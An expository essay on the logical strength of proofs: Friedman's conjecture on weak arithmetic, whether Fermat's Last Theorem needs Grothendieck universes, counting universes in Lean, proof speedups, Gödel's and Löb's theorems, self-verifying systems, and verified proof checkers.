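Lean is as strong as ZFC∞, yet people use it to verify claims about finite tables and whole-number arithmetic that probably need no more than PRA. Mathematicians similarly prove facts about whole numbers using complex functions and infinite sets of infinite sets. A proof can therefore use a far stronger system than its theorem needs. A stronger system makes some proofs much shorter and easier to organize, but it also assumes more.

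### Friedman's conjecture

In *grand conjectures*, a posting to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, Friedman (1999) proposed that theorems almost always need a far weaker system than the one used to prove them. He conjectured that elementary function arithmetic (EFA) can prove every theorem in the journal *Annals of Mathematics* whose statement concerns only finite objects. EFA has the usual rules for addition, multiplication and exponentiation, but it allows induction only for statements whose quantifiers all have an upper limit, such as "some number below n divides n".

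EFA is weaker than PRA. It proves that 2^n exists for every n, as does 2^(2^n), and so on for any fixed number of exponentials. But it can't prove that a tower of n twos exists for every n, because it can't prove that iterated exponentiation is total (Avigad 2003, *Number theory and elementary arithmetic*). So if EFA proves that for every n there is an m that passes some simple test, the smallest such m is below a tower of twos of some fixed height with n at the top.

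Avigad nevertheless calls EFA "remarkably robust". One of the best examples is the prime number theorem, which describes how common primes are among large numbers. Its classical proof uses complex analysis, and Takeuti showed in 1978 how to do enough of this analysis at the level of PA. Sudac later used a fragment of PA that has the same Π2 theorems as PRA, and Cornaros and Dimitracopoulos needed only EFA. James Hanson outlines this history in the forum thread *Reverse mathematics and Dirichlet's theorem(Arithmetic prog)* (Pitkänen, 2025). He says the results are about Dirichlet's theorem, but the titles of the last two papers name the prime number theorem.

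To avoid rewriting such proofs by hand, logicians usually look for a stronger system that supports the analysis but proves no statements of the relevant kind that the weaker system can't. WKL0, for example, supports a good deal of complex analysis, and PRA proves all of its Π2 theorems. *Elimination of analytic methods in number theory* (Gerard, 1998) quotes a message in which Simpson reports checking to his own satisfaction that the usual proof of Dirichlet's theorem works in WKL0. Dirichlet's theorem, which implies, for instance, that infinitely many primes end in 7, is a Π2 statement, so PRA proves it too.

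*Foundations* (2020) reports that no published theorem is known to be naturally statable in PRA but unprovable there, except for theorems that logicians designed for the purpose. Friedman's conjecture needs the same exception, because a few months before he stated it, the *Annals* had published Friedman (1998), a 91-page paper about finite statements that require large cardinals.

The worked examples mostly come from older number theory. In a 2002 posting about his survey, Avigad agreed that logicians were a long way from knowing whether weak systems were strong enough for the mathematics used to prove Fermat's Last Theorem.

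### Did the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem use universes?

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. The first proof, which Andrew Wiles published in 1995, relies on methods developed by Alexander Grothendieck. These methods study a system of equations through an enormous category of structures attached to it. Grothendieck wanted to treat these categories as ordinary objects, so he assumed that every set belongs to a universe. This assumption goes beyond ZFC and is also Mizar's axiom.

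*What Does It Take to Prove Fermat's Last Theorem?* (McLarty 2010) traces one chain of citations from Wiles back to universes. Wiles describes the turning point of his search as a step that follows from Grothendieck's duality theory. For the details he cites a 1977 paper by Barry Mazur, which cites a 1961 volume by Grothendieck and Jean Dieudonné. In that volume they form categories whose members are maps between categories that are already too big to be sets, and Grothendieck used universes as the foundation for this. McLarty concludes that the published proof uses universes "in fact", meaning that they occur in proofs Wiles cites as steps in his own. But "in principle" a proof certainly needs much less than ZFC.

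Kevin Buzzard, who leads a project to formalize the theorem in Lean, rejects the claim about Wiles as an old and incorrect rumour. In the forum thread *Consistency strength bounds from Lean proofs* (Hanson, 2025), he explains that Pierre Deligne rewrote étale cohomology, one of Grothendieck's main tools, to show that its famous applications work in ZFC. Several textbooks then did the same. According to Buzzard, people who only followed the references mistook the assumptions of a very general theory for assumptions of Wiles's proof. His examples concern étale cohomology, so they don't directly answer McLarty's chain of citations, which goes through duality theory.

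Both sides agree that the proof does not need universes, but they disagree about whether a proof uses everything in the sources it cites. Friedman's posting gives the example of a paper about finite fields that cites a textbook for the fact that a field has an algebraic closure, a larger field in which every polynomial equation has a solution. The textbook proves this for all fields, which requires a form of the axiom of choice, but the paper needs it only for finite fields, which do not. Friedman calls this use of the axiom "fake" because one can remove it by restricting the cited theorem, without a new idea. He conjectured that every use of universes behind a proof in the *Annals* is fake in the same way. If he is right, the proof itself does not use universes, as Buzzard says, even though the sources it cites do, as McLarty says.

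### How much does the theorem need?

*The large structures of Grothendieck founded on finite order arithmetic* (McLarty, 2011) shows that Grothendieck's general tools work in finite-order arithmetic, which is far weaker than even set theory without universes. Finite-order arithmetic has sets of every finite level, like the logic of HOL Light, and the two are about equally strong.

For convenience, McLarty works in an equally strong set theory. It lacks replacement, and a formula can define a subset only if each of its quantifiers ranges over a specified set. For any particular number n, such as 12, this theory proves that one can take the power set of ℕ n times, but it can't prove that this is possible for every n. Many standard constructions have to change as a result. For example, textbooks build an infinite sequence of algebraic structures, each from the one before, and use replacement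 to collect the whole sequence into a set. McLarty instead finds a single set of functions, fixed in advance, that is large enough for every stage.

The very large categories become classes, and above those are collections of classes. *Andrew Wiles' Proof of Fermat's Last Theorem* (2023) emphasizes that this class theory is conservative over the set theory, so it proves nothing new about sets. No weaker system could support the tools in full generality, because even one of Grothendieck's categories has the strength of finite-order arithmetic if it contains an infinite set.

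Fermat's Last Theorem may need a much weaker system than the general tools do. McLarty thinks it probably needs nothing beyond PA, but nobody has found a proof in PA. The logician Angus Macintyre has outlined a plan for one, which would replace the real numbers and other infinite completions in Wiles's proof with finite approximations that PA can describe. Some steps would require numerical bounds that nobody knows yet. A 2019 reply in the mailing-list thread *query about proving Fermat's last theorem in first-order PA* reports that logicians were still studying the background theories and were far from reaching the details of Wiles's own argument. There is no separate strategy for a proof in EFA.

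Some systems are known to be too weak to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. In 1964 Shepherdson constructed a model of arithmetic in which x³ + y³ = z³ has a nonzero solution, as Glivický and Kala recall in *Fermat's Last Theorem and Catalan's Conjecture in Weak Exponential Arithmetics* (2016). The model satisfies induction for every quantifier-free formula about addition and multiplication, so such induction isn't enough to prove even the case n = 3. Smith showed in 1992 that allowing bounded existential quantifiers in the induction is enough to prove the theorem for some even exponents, including 4, 6 and 10.

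### Why Lean doesn't report how much strength a proof used

When Buzzard's project is complete, its proof will depend on Lean's inaccessible cardinals, even though he insists that Wiles's proof does not. Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem, but the list omits most of Lean's logical strength because universes and inductive types are built into its rules. Hanson points out that Lean would list no axioms for a constructive proof of Con(PA).

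Counting the universes a proof uses gives an upper bound on the strength it needs. In the forum thread *Theory of Lean with n universes* (Rute, 2024), Carneiro confirms that a proof with n universes also works in ZFC with n inaccessible cardinals, give or take one. He once wrote a program to count universes and found that Lean's main library, Mathlib, used only four or five. Some trivial facts about finite sets used that many too, because ordinary definitions refer to universes. The definition of a group, for example, is a function that takes any type and returns the type of group structures on it. A function on all types in one universe belongs to the next universe up, although a set theorist can talk about groups without any universe.

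The count also has to include the universes the kernel uses, since the kernel may use a higher universe when it compares two expressions. Carneiro's solution is a modified kernel that reports an error whenever it encounters a universe above a chosen limit. If this kernel accepts a proof with the limit set to 18, the theorem holds in ZFC with 18 inaccessible cardinals.

He still considers this a "boring upper bound", because it can't show that a proof works in ZFC itself. Fermat's Last Theorem and Con(ZFC) are both Π1 statements, and Lean proofs of them might use the same number of universes. But ZFC proves Fermat's Last Theorem and, if ZFC is consistent, it cannot prove Con(ZFC).

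To distinguish such cases, Carneiro proposes interpreting Lean's universes as smaller sets that ZFC can prove to exist, which he calls almost-universes. For example, the set V(ω+ω) from the model of HOL contains the power set of each of its members, so many ordinary constructions stay inside it. But Lean users can build types that are too large for it, such as the type of all pairs (n, x) where x belongs to the nth iterated power set of ℕ. A checker would have to confirm that every construction in a proof stays inside the almost-universe. If so, the theorem holds in ZFC, and nobody has to rewrite the proof.

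It is hard to find almost-universes that cover most of what Lean users do, and in May 2025 Carneiro said that his candidates weren't great. Hanson suggested sets that would place some function types one universe higher than Lean does. Feferman's older idea is to add universes that satisfy the same first-order statements as the whole world of sets, which yields no new theorems about ordinary sets. Hanson expects these universes to fit type theory badly, because what is special about a smaller one can't be expressed inside a larger one. The abstract for *Lean Meta-theory*, an Isaac Newton Institute talk, mentions new results on the strength of Lean's inductive types and their consequences for building a tool to check whether Lean proofs work in ZFC.

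### How strength shortens proofs

In 1936, Gödel announced that no computable function bounds how much a stronger system can shorten proofs. To see how, let N be a huge number with a short description, such as 10^(10^100). A standard method for self-reference lets us write an arithmetical sentence G that means "PA has no proof of G with fewer than N symbols".

Suppose PA had a proof of G with fewer than N symbols. PA could then prove that this proof exists, which refutes G, so PA would prove both G and its negation. So if PA is consistent, G is true. PA can prove G by checking every text with fewer than N symbols, but because G is true, every PA proof of G has at least N symbols. PA + Con(PA) can prove G in a few pages by the argument in this paragraph.

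The same thing happens whenever someone adds an unprovable axiom φ to a consistent formal system T that contains elementary arithmetic. For every computable function f, some theorem of T has a proof of n symbols in T + φ, for some n, but no proof in T with f(n) symbols or fewer. Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski found a short argument for this:

1. Suppose that f does limit the length of the T-proofs.
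2. For any sentence ψ, the statement "φ or ψ" has a short proof in T + φ, because φ is an axiom there.
3. A program can therefore find out whether T proves "φ or ψ" by checking every T-proof up to the limit that f gives.
4. T proves "φ or ψ" exactly when T + ¬φ proves ψ, so the program can decide what T + ¬φ proves.
5. No program can do this, because T + ¬φ is consistent and contains elementary arithmetic.

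Both arguments produce artificial sentences. In 1987, the philosopher George Boolos published an example that is easier to grasp. It has five premises, where 2 means 1 + 1 and so on:

1. f(n, 1) = 2.
2. f(1, x+1) = f(1, x) + 2.
3. f(n+1, x+1) = f(n, f(n+1, x)).
4. 1 has the property D.
5. If x has the property D, so does x + 1.

The conclusion is that f(5, 5) has the property D. This obviously follows, because D passes from 1 to 2, from 2 to 3, and so on. But f grows like Ackermann's function: f(1, x) is 2x, f(2, x) is 2^x, and f(3, x) is a tower of x twos. Already f(4, 4) is a tower of 65,536 twos, and f(5, 5) is vastly larger. A proof that uses premise 5 once for each number up to f(5, 5) would be too long to write out. Boolos showed that even with lemmas, any proof in a standard first-order system, where quantifiers range only over objects, has at least f(4, 4) symbols.

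Second-order logic also has quantifiers over sets of objects, and in it the proof takes about a page. Let N be the set of objects that belong to every set that contains 1 and is closed under adding 1. By premises 4 and 5, the objects with property D form such a set, so everything in N has property D. The rest of the proof shows that f(5, 5) is in N.

Call n good if f(n, x) is in N for every x in N. The number 1 is good, because f(1, 1) is 2 and each later value is 2 more than the one before. If n is good, then n + 1 is good too. The first value, f(n+1, 1), is 2, which is in N. Whenever f(n+1, x) is in N, f(n+1, x+1) is also in N, by premise 3 and the goodness of n. The good objects therefore include 1 and are closed under adding 1, so everything in N is good. Since 5 is in N, it is good, and so f(5, 5) is in N.

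The short proof works because it can define N and the set of good objects. ZFC is a first-order theory, but its axioms supply these sets, so it gives an equally short proof.

Ordinary mathematics offers less extreme cases. A proof of Dirichlet's theorem in PRA takes about 100 pages. McLarty expects that people will find and understand any proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a weak system only by applying general theorems to a shorter proof in a stronger one. He says Wiles's proof is short compared with one in a weak system. Avigad warns that length is a crude measure of what strong axioms contribute, because even if an elementary proof exists, it might encode infinite objects that a reader has to recognize to understand it.

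### The type of all types

Stronger axioms can also turn out to be inconsistent. In 1971, Per Martin-Löf proposed his first type theory, which had a type of all types that was a member of itself. Girard soon derived a contradiction from the theory.

Girard's paradox uses well-orderings. Let W be the type of all well-orderings, arranged by length, with orderings of equal length treated as the same. W is itself a well-ordering, and every well-ordering A is exactly as long as the part of W before A. For instance, three orderings come before the one with three items, namely those with zero, one and two items. If there is a type of all types, then W is one of its own members, so W is as long as the part of W before W. This is a contradiction, because a well-ordering is always longer than the part of it before any one of its members.

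A hierarchy of universes blocks the argument. The well-orderings of types in one universe form a type W in the next universe, so W is not among its own members. Agda and Rocq both have a setting that turns this restriction off, and turning it off lets a user prove any statement.

Similarly, in set theory, William Reinhardt proposed an axiom for an extremely large cardinal in the late 1960s, and Kenneth Kunen proved in 1971 that it contradicts ZFC. Nobody has found a contradiction in ZFC∞, whose cardinals are far smaller. Still, if ZFC∞ is consistent, every weaker system on the ladder is too, including PA, so it makes no sense to be more confident in ZFC∞ than in PA.

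### Weak foundations or strong ones?

A proof in a weak system is easier to reuse, because every stronger system can repeat it, and it often provides more information. Friedman mentions a theorem of Hilbert's, which implies that any infinite system of polynomial equations in finitely many unknowns follows from finitely many of its equations. Earlier mathematicians had proved special cases by long calculations. Hilbert's abstract argument was much simpler and covered every case, but the calculations also gave bounds on how many equations are needed and how complicated they can be. For a program that must finish on time, such bounds may be more useful than the theorem.

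Those who prefer strong foundations mostly want to keep proofs manageable. According to Buzzard, people knew in the 1990s how to remove categories from part of Wiles's argument, but nobody wanted to because the result would have been so hard to read. A strong logic also doesn't require a complicated kernel. Metamath's main library assumes ZFC, and some of the programs that check it are only a few hundred lines long.

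Some theorems also need a stronger system. In a 2006 posting, *Comments on Feferman on Hellman*, Friedman recalls being convinced early on that concrete problems never need much abstract set theory, until two theorems made him question this. One is Kruskal's theorem, which says that in any infinite sequence of finite trees, some tree fits inside a later one. ATR0, the fourth of the five main systems of reverse mathematics, can't prove it. The other is the graph minor theorem, a similar statement about networks, which even the fifth system, Π11-CA0, can't prove. Both theorems have finite versions that are just as hard to prove.

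Friedman has since looked for finite statements that need far stronger axioms. *The Limits of Arithmetical Pluralism* (2026) describes an explicit Π1 sentence that he announced in 2025. The sentence is equivalent, over weak arithmetic, to the consistency of ZFC with certain cardinals much larger than the first inaccessible ones. In his 1998 paper, Friedman predicted that mathematicians would come to use such axioms routinely for concrete problems. Whether his examples belong to mainstream mathematics is still controversial, and his own conjecture about EFA implies that existing number theory contains hardly any statements that need such axioms.

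For most software, strong axioms are a convenience. If the claim is Π1, a user who accepts a Lean proof has to assume only that ZFC∞ is consistent, which seems a small assumption to make in return for a readable proof and a large library. A proof in a weaker system is worth the extra work when the user needs an explicit bound or doubts the consistency of the stronger system.

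## Can a consistent system prove its own consistency?

Someone who accepts a Lean proof of a Π1 claim has to assume that ZFC∞ is consistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out proving this in ZFC∞ itself. But the theorem holds only under specific hypotheses, and logicians have found several systems and consistency statements to which it does not apply.

### What the theorem assumes

Let T be a formal system that contains some arithmetic. Write □φ for the arithmetical sentence expressing that some number encodes a T-proof of φ. Con(T) is then the sentence ¬□(0 = 1). The usual proof of Gödel's theorem relies on three facts about □, called the derivability conditions:

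1. If T proves φ, then T proves □φ.
2. T proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ).
3. T proves □φ → □□φ.

The first condition holds because checking a given proof is a finite calculation, which T can reproduce. The second holds because a proof of φ → ψ followed by a proof of φ gives a proof of ψ. The third is that T can prove the first, and it is the hardest to establish because T has to prove a statement about every possible proof.

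Gödel's theorem states that if T is consistent and □ satisfies the three conditions, then T does not prove Con(T). Grobner (2026) explains in *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem* that the conditions hold for any system that allows induction on statements of the form "some number passes this computable test". They can fail in Robinson arithmetic, which has no induction. Robinson arithmetic still cannot prove its own consistency, but the argument is less direct. Grobner also mentions that Robert Jeroslow needed only two of the three conditions after slightly rewording the consistency statement.

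Popescu and Traytel (2021) gave a machine-checked proof of the theorem in Isabelle/HOL. Their version does not assume that T's theorems are true.

### Löb's theorem

In 1955, Martin Löb proved a more general result. If T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

The proof uses a sentence L that is equivalent, in T, to □L → φ, or in words, "if T proves this sentence, then φ". The standard method for self-reference supplies such a sentence for any φ. If T proves □φ → φ, then T also proves each of the following lines.

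| Line | T proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | L → (□L → φ) | Choice of L |
| 2 | □(L → (□L → φ)) | Condition 1, from line 1 |
| 3 | □L → □(□L → φ) | Condition 2, from line 2 |
| 4 | □L → (□□L → □φ) | Condition 2, from line 3 |
| 5 | □L → □□L | Condition 3 |
| 6 | □L → □φ | Lines 4 and 5 |
| 7 | □φ → φ | Assumption |
| 8 | □L → φ | Lines 6 and 7 |
| 9 | L | Line 8 and choice of L |
| 10 | □L | Condition 1, from line 9 |
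| 11 | φ | Lines 8 and 10 |

Gödel's theorem follows from Löb's theorem when φ is 0 = 1. Since T proves that 0 = 1 is false, Con(T) is equivalent in T to □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1. If T proves Con(T), it also proves this implication, so by Löb's theorem it proves 0 = 1. A system that meets the three conditions and proves its own consistency is therefore inconsistent.

According to Detlefsen's *Gödel's theorems* (1998), the main step in Gödel's argument is to formalize the first incompleteness theorem inside the system T. Gödel's sentence G is equivalent to "T does not prove G", and the first theorem shows that if T is consistent, it does not prove G. T can carry out this argument, so it proves that Con(T), the statement that T is consistent, implies G. If T also proved Con(T), it would prove G, which a consistent T can't do.

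Löb's theorem restricts what T can prove about its own reliability. T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ" only when φ is already a theorem of T, which makes the statement useless. For example, anyone who believes PA's axioms will accept "if PA proves Goldbach's conjecture, then the conjecture is true", but PA proves this statement only if it already proves the conjecture.

The obstacle is the phrase "some number encodes a proof". For any particular text p, PA proves "if p is a PA proof of φ, then φ". If p is a proof of φ, then PA proves φ and therefore the implication. If it isn't, PA can prove that by checking p, and the implication again follows. In *Properties of Selector Proofs*, Gadsby (2025) credits this observation to Gödel. PA can thus prove the implication for each particular p, but it can't always prove "if some number encodes a PA proof of φ, then φ".

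### What would a self-proof be worth?

Even if Gödel's theorem were false, a proof of Con(T) in T would give a doubter very little reason to trust T. An inconsistent system proves every sentence, including the one that expresses its own consistency, so anyone who suspects that T is inconsistent should expect such a proof to exist.

A system's proof of its own inconsistency is no more reliable than a proof of its own consistency. If ZFC is consistent, so is ZFC + ¬Con(ZFC), which adds the axiom that ZFC is inconsistent. Because this system contains ZFC, it proves that it is itself inconsistent.

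A proof that T is consistent can persuade someone only if they trust its assumptions more than they trust T. Hilbert hoped to use only a small, uncontroversial part of T, but T can't prove its own consistency, so no part of it can either. Gentzen's consistency proof for PA therefore adds an induction principle that PA lacks.

### Changing what counts as a proof

The simplest way to evade the theorem is to change the formula for provability. Grobner's example is "T proves x, and x is not 0 = 1". With this formula, any system can prove in one line that 0 = 1 is not "provable", but the formula doesn't satisfy the derivability conditions.

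J. Barkley Rosser's version is less obviously a trick. It counts p as a proof of φ only if no smaller number encodes a proof of ¬φ. In the mailing-list thread *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"* (Artemov, 2019), Richard Kimberly Heck points out that Robinson arithmetic proves every consistent system consistent in this sense. It also proves this for many inconsistent systems, including any whose first proof of 0 ≠ 1 comes before its first proof of 0 = 1.

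Michael Detlefsen questioned whether the derivability conditions are essential to the notion of provability. Auerbach's *How to Say Things with Formalisms* defends them. Auerbach's position is more convincing for proof checkers, because a checker that followed Rosser's rule would reject a correct proof whenever an earlier text proved the opposite. It would therefore hide contradictions instead of showing that there are none.

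Solomon Feferman found a subtler evasion in 1960, which changes the definition of the axioms but not the rules of proof. Under his definition, x is an axiom if it is an axiom of PA and is consistent with all the PA axioms with smaller code numbers taken together. If PA is consistent, this definition picks out the same axioms as the old one.

PA can prove that the system with these axioms is consistent, by considering two cases:

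1. If PA is consistent, nothing has changed, so the new system is consistent.
2. If PA is inconsistent, some axiom on the list is the first to produce a contradiction with those before it. The new definition leaves out this axiom and all later ones, and the axioms before it are consistent.

The same argument works for any list of axioms, even an inconsistent one such as PA with 0 = 1 added, because it proves only that the longest consistent part of the list is consistent.

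The provability formula for Feferman's system satisfies the first two derivability conditions. The first holds because PA proves the consistency of each finite set of its axioms, so it can prove that each real axiom meets the new definition. The third condition must fail, since otherwise Löb's proof would apply. A checker could not use this definition, because confirming that something is an axiom means ruling out infinitely many possible contradictions.

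Feferman recalls in *My route to arithmetization* using his definition of the axioms for a different purpose, to show that PA can interpret PA + ¬Con(PA). The definition also shows that Gödel's second incompleteness theorem depends on how one describes the axioms, even when two descriptions pick out the same axioms.

### Willard's self-verifying systems

Dan Willard instead weakened the arithmetic. In papers from 1993 onward, he constructed systems that prove their own consistency with an ordinary formula for provability. These systems can express that z is the product of x and y, but they cannot prove that every pair of numbers has a product.

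This matters because multiplication produces large numbers quickly. Doubling 2 ten times gives a number with 12 binary digits, while squaring it ten times gives one with 1,025. Gödel's argument turns any proof into a longer proof about that proof, which requires numbers large enough to encode the longer proof. Roughly speaking, Willard's systems cannot prove that these numbers exist, so the argument fails.

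Each of Willard's systems has its own consistency as an axiom, rather than deriving it from simpler principles. The axiom is self-referential, stating that no contradiction follows from the other axioms together with this one. The proof of consistency is therefore one line long. By Gödel's theorem, adding the same kind of axiom to PA would produce a contradiction, so Willard had to prove separately, in a stronger theory, that it does not produce one in his systems.

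Such systems are tightly limited. Those that can prove that every two numbers have a sum prove only that no cut-free proof (one that uses no lemmas) leads to a contradiction. To cover ordinary proofs, Willard also had to give up the theorem that sums always exist. Willard's *A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results* (2011) restates the result that adding the assumption that products always exist makes two of the cut-free systems inconsistent. One of his systems can nevertheless prove that a form of floating-point multiplication always gives a result.

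This is a serious drawback for software verification. The square-root program computes (r+1)·(r+1) on every pass, and a proof that it halts must assume that this number exists. The benefit is also doubtful, since a reader who distrusts such a system has no reason to believe the axiom that it is consistent.

### Artemov's selector proofs

The logician Sergei Artemov argues that Peano arithmetic (PA) does prove its own consistency and that logicians have been using the wrong statement to express it. In *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency* (Artemov, 2024), he represents consistency as an infinite series of statements instead of the single sentence Con(PA). The nth statement is "n does not encode a PA proof of 0 = 1".

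If PA is consistent, it proves every statement in the series, because each can be checked by a finite calculation. Artemov also requires a selector proof of the series. This consists of a program, called the selector, that writes out a PA proof of the nth statement for any n, and a single PA proof that the program always succeeds.

His selector works as follows. No arithmetical formula defines truth for all arithmetical statements, but for each k there is a formula that defines it for statements with at most k layers of quantifiers. Given a derivation D, the selector:

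1. finds a k large enough for every statement in D;
2. writes a PA proof that every line of D is true according to the formula for k, because the axioms used are true and the rules preserve truth;
3. adds a proof that 0 = 1 is not true according to this formula;
4. concludes that 0 = 1 is not a line of D.

PA proves that this procedure works for every derivation. It doesn't follow that PA proves Con(PA), because no single k is large enough for all derivations. *Provability of Consistency* (Artemov, 2026) calls a selector proof "compact" if all the proofs it produces use only a fixed finite set of PA's axioms. Gödel's theorem does rule out compact proofs of PA's consistency. Grobner extends the method to ZF and many stronger theories.

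Artemov rejects Con(PA) because it covers not just the natural numbers but also the extra "numbers" in some structures that satisfy PA's axioms. One of these extras can appear to encode a proof of 0 = 1, but it does not correspond to any finite text, so Artemov considers it irrelevant to whether PA is consistent.

The mathematics is sound, but logicians disagree about what it shows. In *Forward*, a mailing-list posting, Chow (2019) thought that results of this kind had long been known. Another objection is that extra numbers affect every Π1 statement in the same way. For example, the claim that a program never reaches an error state can also fail at an extra number, yet nobody replaces that claim with an infinite series of claims about individual steps.

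In the 2019 thread, Heck objected that a weak arithmetic proves, even of the inconsistent system PA + 0 = 1, that for every n the system proves that n does not encode a proof of 0 = 1. Artemov replied that this was not his proposal, since he requires an explicit selector.

An explicit selector is not enough by itself. Artemov's 2024 paper gives a "fake" selector, a program that checks whether n encodes a proof of 0 = 1. If n doesn't, the program writes out the check as a proof of that fact. If n does, the program still proves that n doesn't, since anything follows from a contradiction. PA proves that this program always succeeds, and the same construction works for inconsistent systems.

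Gadsby's paper shows that the formal part establishes little. For any computable test F, PA has a selector proof of the series F(0), F(1), F(2) and so on exactly when PA proves that Con(PA) implies "F(n) for every n". If F is the test for not being a proof of 0 = 1, PA only has to prove "Con(PA) implies Con(PA)", which is trivial. The result also explains why PA has no selector proof of the consistency of PA + Con(PA), a limit that Taishi Kurahashi and Morgan Sinclaire had found independently. If PA had such a proof, PA + Con(PA) would prove its own consistency.

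Artemov answers that a consistency proof consists of an informal mathematical argument that is convincing in its own right and a formalization showing that the argument used nothing beyond PA. The fake selector has no convincing argument behind it, so it doesn't count. He adds that the traditional view also depends on informal judgement, because someone has to decide that Con(PA) expresses consistency and Rosser's sentence does not.

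This is a reasonable defence of the claim that PA's own methods are enough for the argument. It doesn't support his further conclusions that users of PA can drop the assumption of consistency and that a logical barrier to self-verifying provers and AI systems has disappeared. A machine can check the formal part, but this doesn't show whether a selector is good or fake. Users can already tell whether a particular derivation ends in 0 = 1 by reading its last line, but they want to know that no derivation ever will. Going from "PA proves this for every n" to "this is true for every n" requires assuming that PA is consistent.

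### Contradictions of limited length

Let Con(T, n) be the statement that no T-proof of a contradiction has n or fewer symbols. This is weaker than the statement that T is consistent. If T is consistent, it can prove Con(T, n) for any given n by checking every text of up to n symbols. But with 50 different symbols, there are about 10^170 texts of 100 symbols.

Pavel Pudlák showed in 1986 that much shorter proofs exist. *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (Freund and Pakhomov, 2017) describes his result: for a large class of natural theories T, the shortest T-proof of Con(T, n) is no longer than some fixed power of n. The method again uses partial definitions of truth. A proof with n symbols contains only formulas with at most n symbols, so T needs to define truth only for those. T can then prove that the axioms are true and that the rules preserve truth, without checking each proof separately.

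Friedman and Pudlák obtained a lower bound by adapting Gödel's argument to proofs of limited length. For some positive ε, every T-proof of Con(T, n) has at least about n^ε symbols. Pudlák notes in *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (2016) that the statement itself is much shorter, because writing n takes only about log n digits.

These short proofs use the whole of T, so they have the same weakness as any other self-proof. Someone who doubts T would want a proof in a weaker system. Chow's *The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018) considers a sceptic who finds only statements such as Con(PA, n) meaningful, and only for feasible n. Pudlák and others conjecture that in weak systems the proofs of these statements grow faster than any power of n. If they are right, any proof the sceptic accepts would rule out only contradictions much shorter than the proof.

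Pudlák also conjectures that T has no polynomial-length proofs of Con(T + Con(T), n). If he is right, the gap between T and the next stronger system extends even to statements that T can settle by finite calculation.

### Reflection principles

By Löb's theorem, a consistent T cannot prove every sentence of the form □φ → φ, but anyone who trusts T can add these sentences as axioms. There are two standard versions:

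- Local reflection consists of the axiom □φ → φ for every sentence φ.
- Uniform reflection consists, for every formula φ(x), of the axiom "for every n, if T proves φ(n), then φ(n)".

Con(T) is the case of local reflection where φ is 0 = 1, and adding other cases lets us prove more. If φ is ¬Con(T), the axiom is "if T proves ¬Con(T), then T is inconsistent". Together with Con(T), it implies that T does not prove ¬Con(T), so T + Con(T) is consistent. T + Con(T) cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent.

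Uniform reflection is stronger still. PA can't prove Goodstein's theorem, but, as Gadsby notes, it proves that for every n, PA proves that the Goodstein sequence from n reaches 0. Uniform reflection for PA lets us drop the inner "PA proves" for all n at once, which gives Goodstein's theorem. In the same way, it lets us derive Con(PA) from Artemov's selector theorem. Kreisel and Azriel Lévy showed in 1968 that adding uniform reflection to PA is equivalent to adding transfinite induction up to ε0 for all arithmetical properties.

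Someone who thinks that T's axioms are true would naturally accept reflection, since the rules of logic lead only from truths to truths. But consistency alone does not justify reflection. For example, PA + ¬Con(PA) is consistent but proves its own inconsistency, so adding the statement that it is consistent produces a contradiction.

### Adding consistency repeatedly

If someone trusts PA enough to add Con(PA), they should presumably trust the new system enough to add its consistency statement too. This gives a sequence in which T₀ is PA and each Tₙ₊₁ is Tₙ + Con(Tₙ). The process can continue past the finite stages, where T_ω combines all their axioms, T_(ω+1) is T_ω + Con(T_ω), and so on through the computable ordinals. Adding a reflection principle at each stage instead gives a faster-growing progression.

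Alan Turing studied these progressions in 1939 and proved that every true Π1 statement is provable at stage ω + 1, if one chooses the right description of the ordinal ω. Feferman showed in 1962 that with uniform reflection, every true statement of arithmetic is provable at some stage below ε0, again for a suitable description.

Turing's proof shows where the information comes from in this apparent way around incompleteness. For any Π1 statement "for every n, P(n)", a program lists the axioms of a system U, starting with those of PA. At step n it tests P(n). While the tests succeed, it adds Con(T₀), Con(T₁) and so on as usual. If a test ever fails, it instead adds Con(U), the statement that U itself is consistent.

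If the Π1 statement is true, no test fails and U is T_ω. Stage ω + 1 then adds Con(U) as an axiom and can prove the statement by contradiction. If P failed for some number, U would have its own consistency as an axiom, so by Gödel's theorem it would be inconsistent, which contradicts the new axiom. So P holds for every number.

The proof gives no reason why P holds. It works for any Π1 statement, including false ones, if we accept the program as a description of stage ω. For a false statement, adding Con(U) produces an inconsistent system. To know that the program describes stage ω correctly, we have to know that no test will fail, which is the statement to be proved. Feferman's theorem similarly depends on a choice of descriptions, and no algorithm can pick out the right ones.

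A natural choice of description avoids this trick, but then each stage proves only a limited range of new statements. To continue through larger ordinals, one must also justify the claim that their descriptions define well-orderings. Adding axioms in this way can't reassure anyone who doubts PA, because every later stage contains PA and would inherit any contradiction in it.

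## What must be assumed to prove a proof checker correct?

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that HOL cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent. In 2006, Harrison used HOL Light to verify a detailed model of its own kernel, and other researchers have since verified checkers for HOL and parts of the checkers for Rocq and Lean. This work is possible despite Gödel's theorem because most of the possible errors in a checker are unrelated to the strength of its logic.

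### Code, rules and models

To say that a checker never accepts a false theorem is to make two claims:

1. The code accepts only what the rules of the formal system derive.
2. Whatever the rules derive is true.

The first claim is about a program that handles text. Someone who believes that ZFC is inconsistent could still prove the claim for a ZFC checker by showing that each branch of the code applies a rule correctly. The claim is Π1, and its proof uses induction on finite objects such as formulas and derivations, so a system as weak as PRA should normally be enough.

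The second claim is about the formal system, not the code. If it holds, the system cannot prove 0 = 1, which is false, so the system is consistent. A proof of the claim therefore has to use an assumption that the system itself cannot prove.

Even the second claim has only one part that the system cannot prove itself. *Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic*, by Kumar, Arthan and colleagues, divides the claim in two. The first part is that the rules preserve truth, so if the axioms hold in some model, everything derived from them holds there too. HOL can prove this about its own rules, because the statement doesn't assume that such a model exists. The second part is that a model of the axioms does exist, and proving this requires a stronger logic. Kumar and colleagues compare the first part to the standard textbook exercise of proving inside ZF that the rules of first-order logic preserve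 truth, which nobody considers circular.

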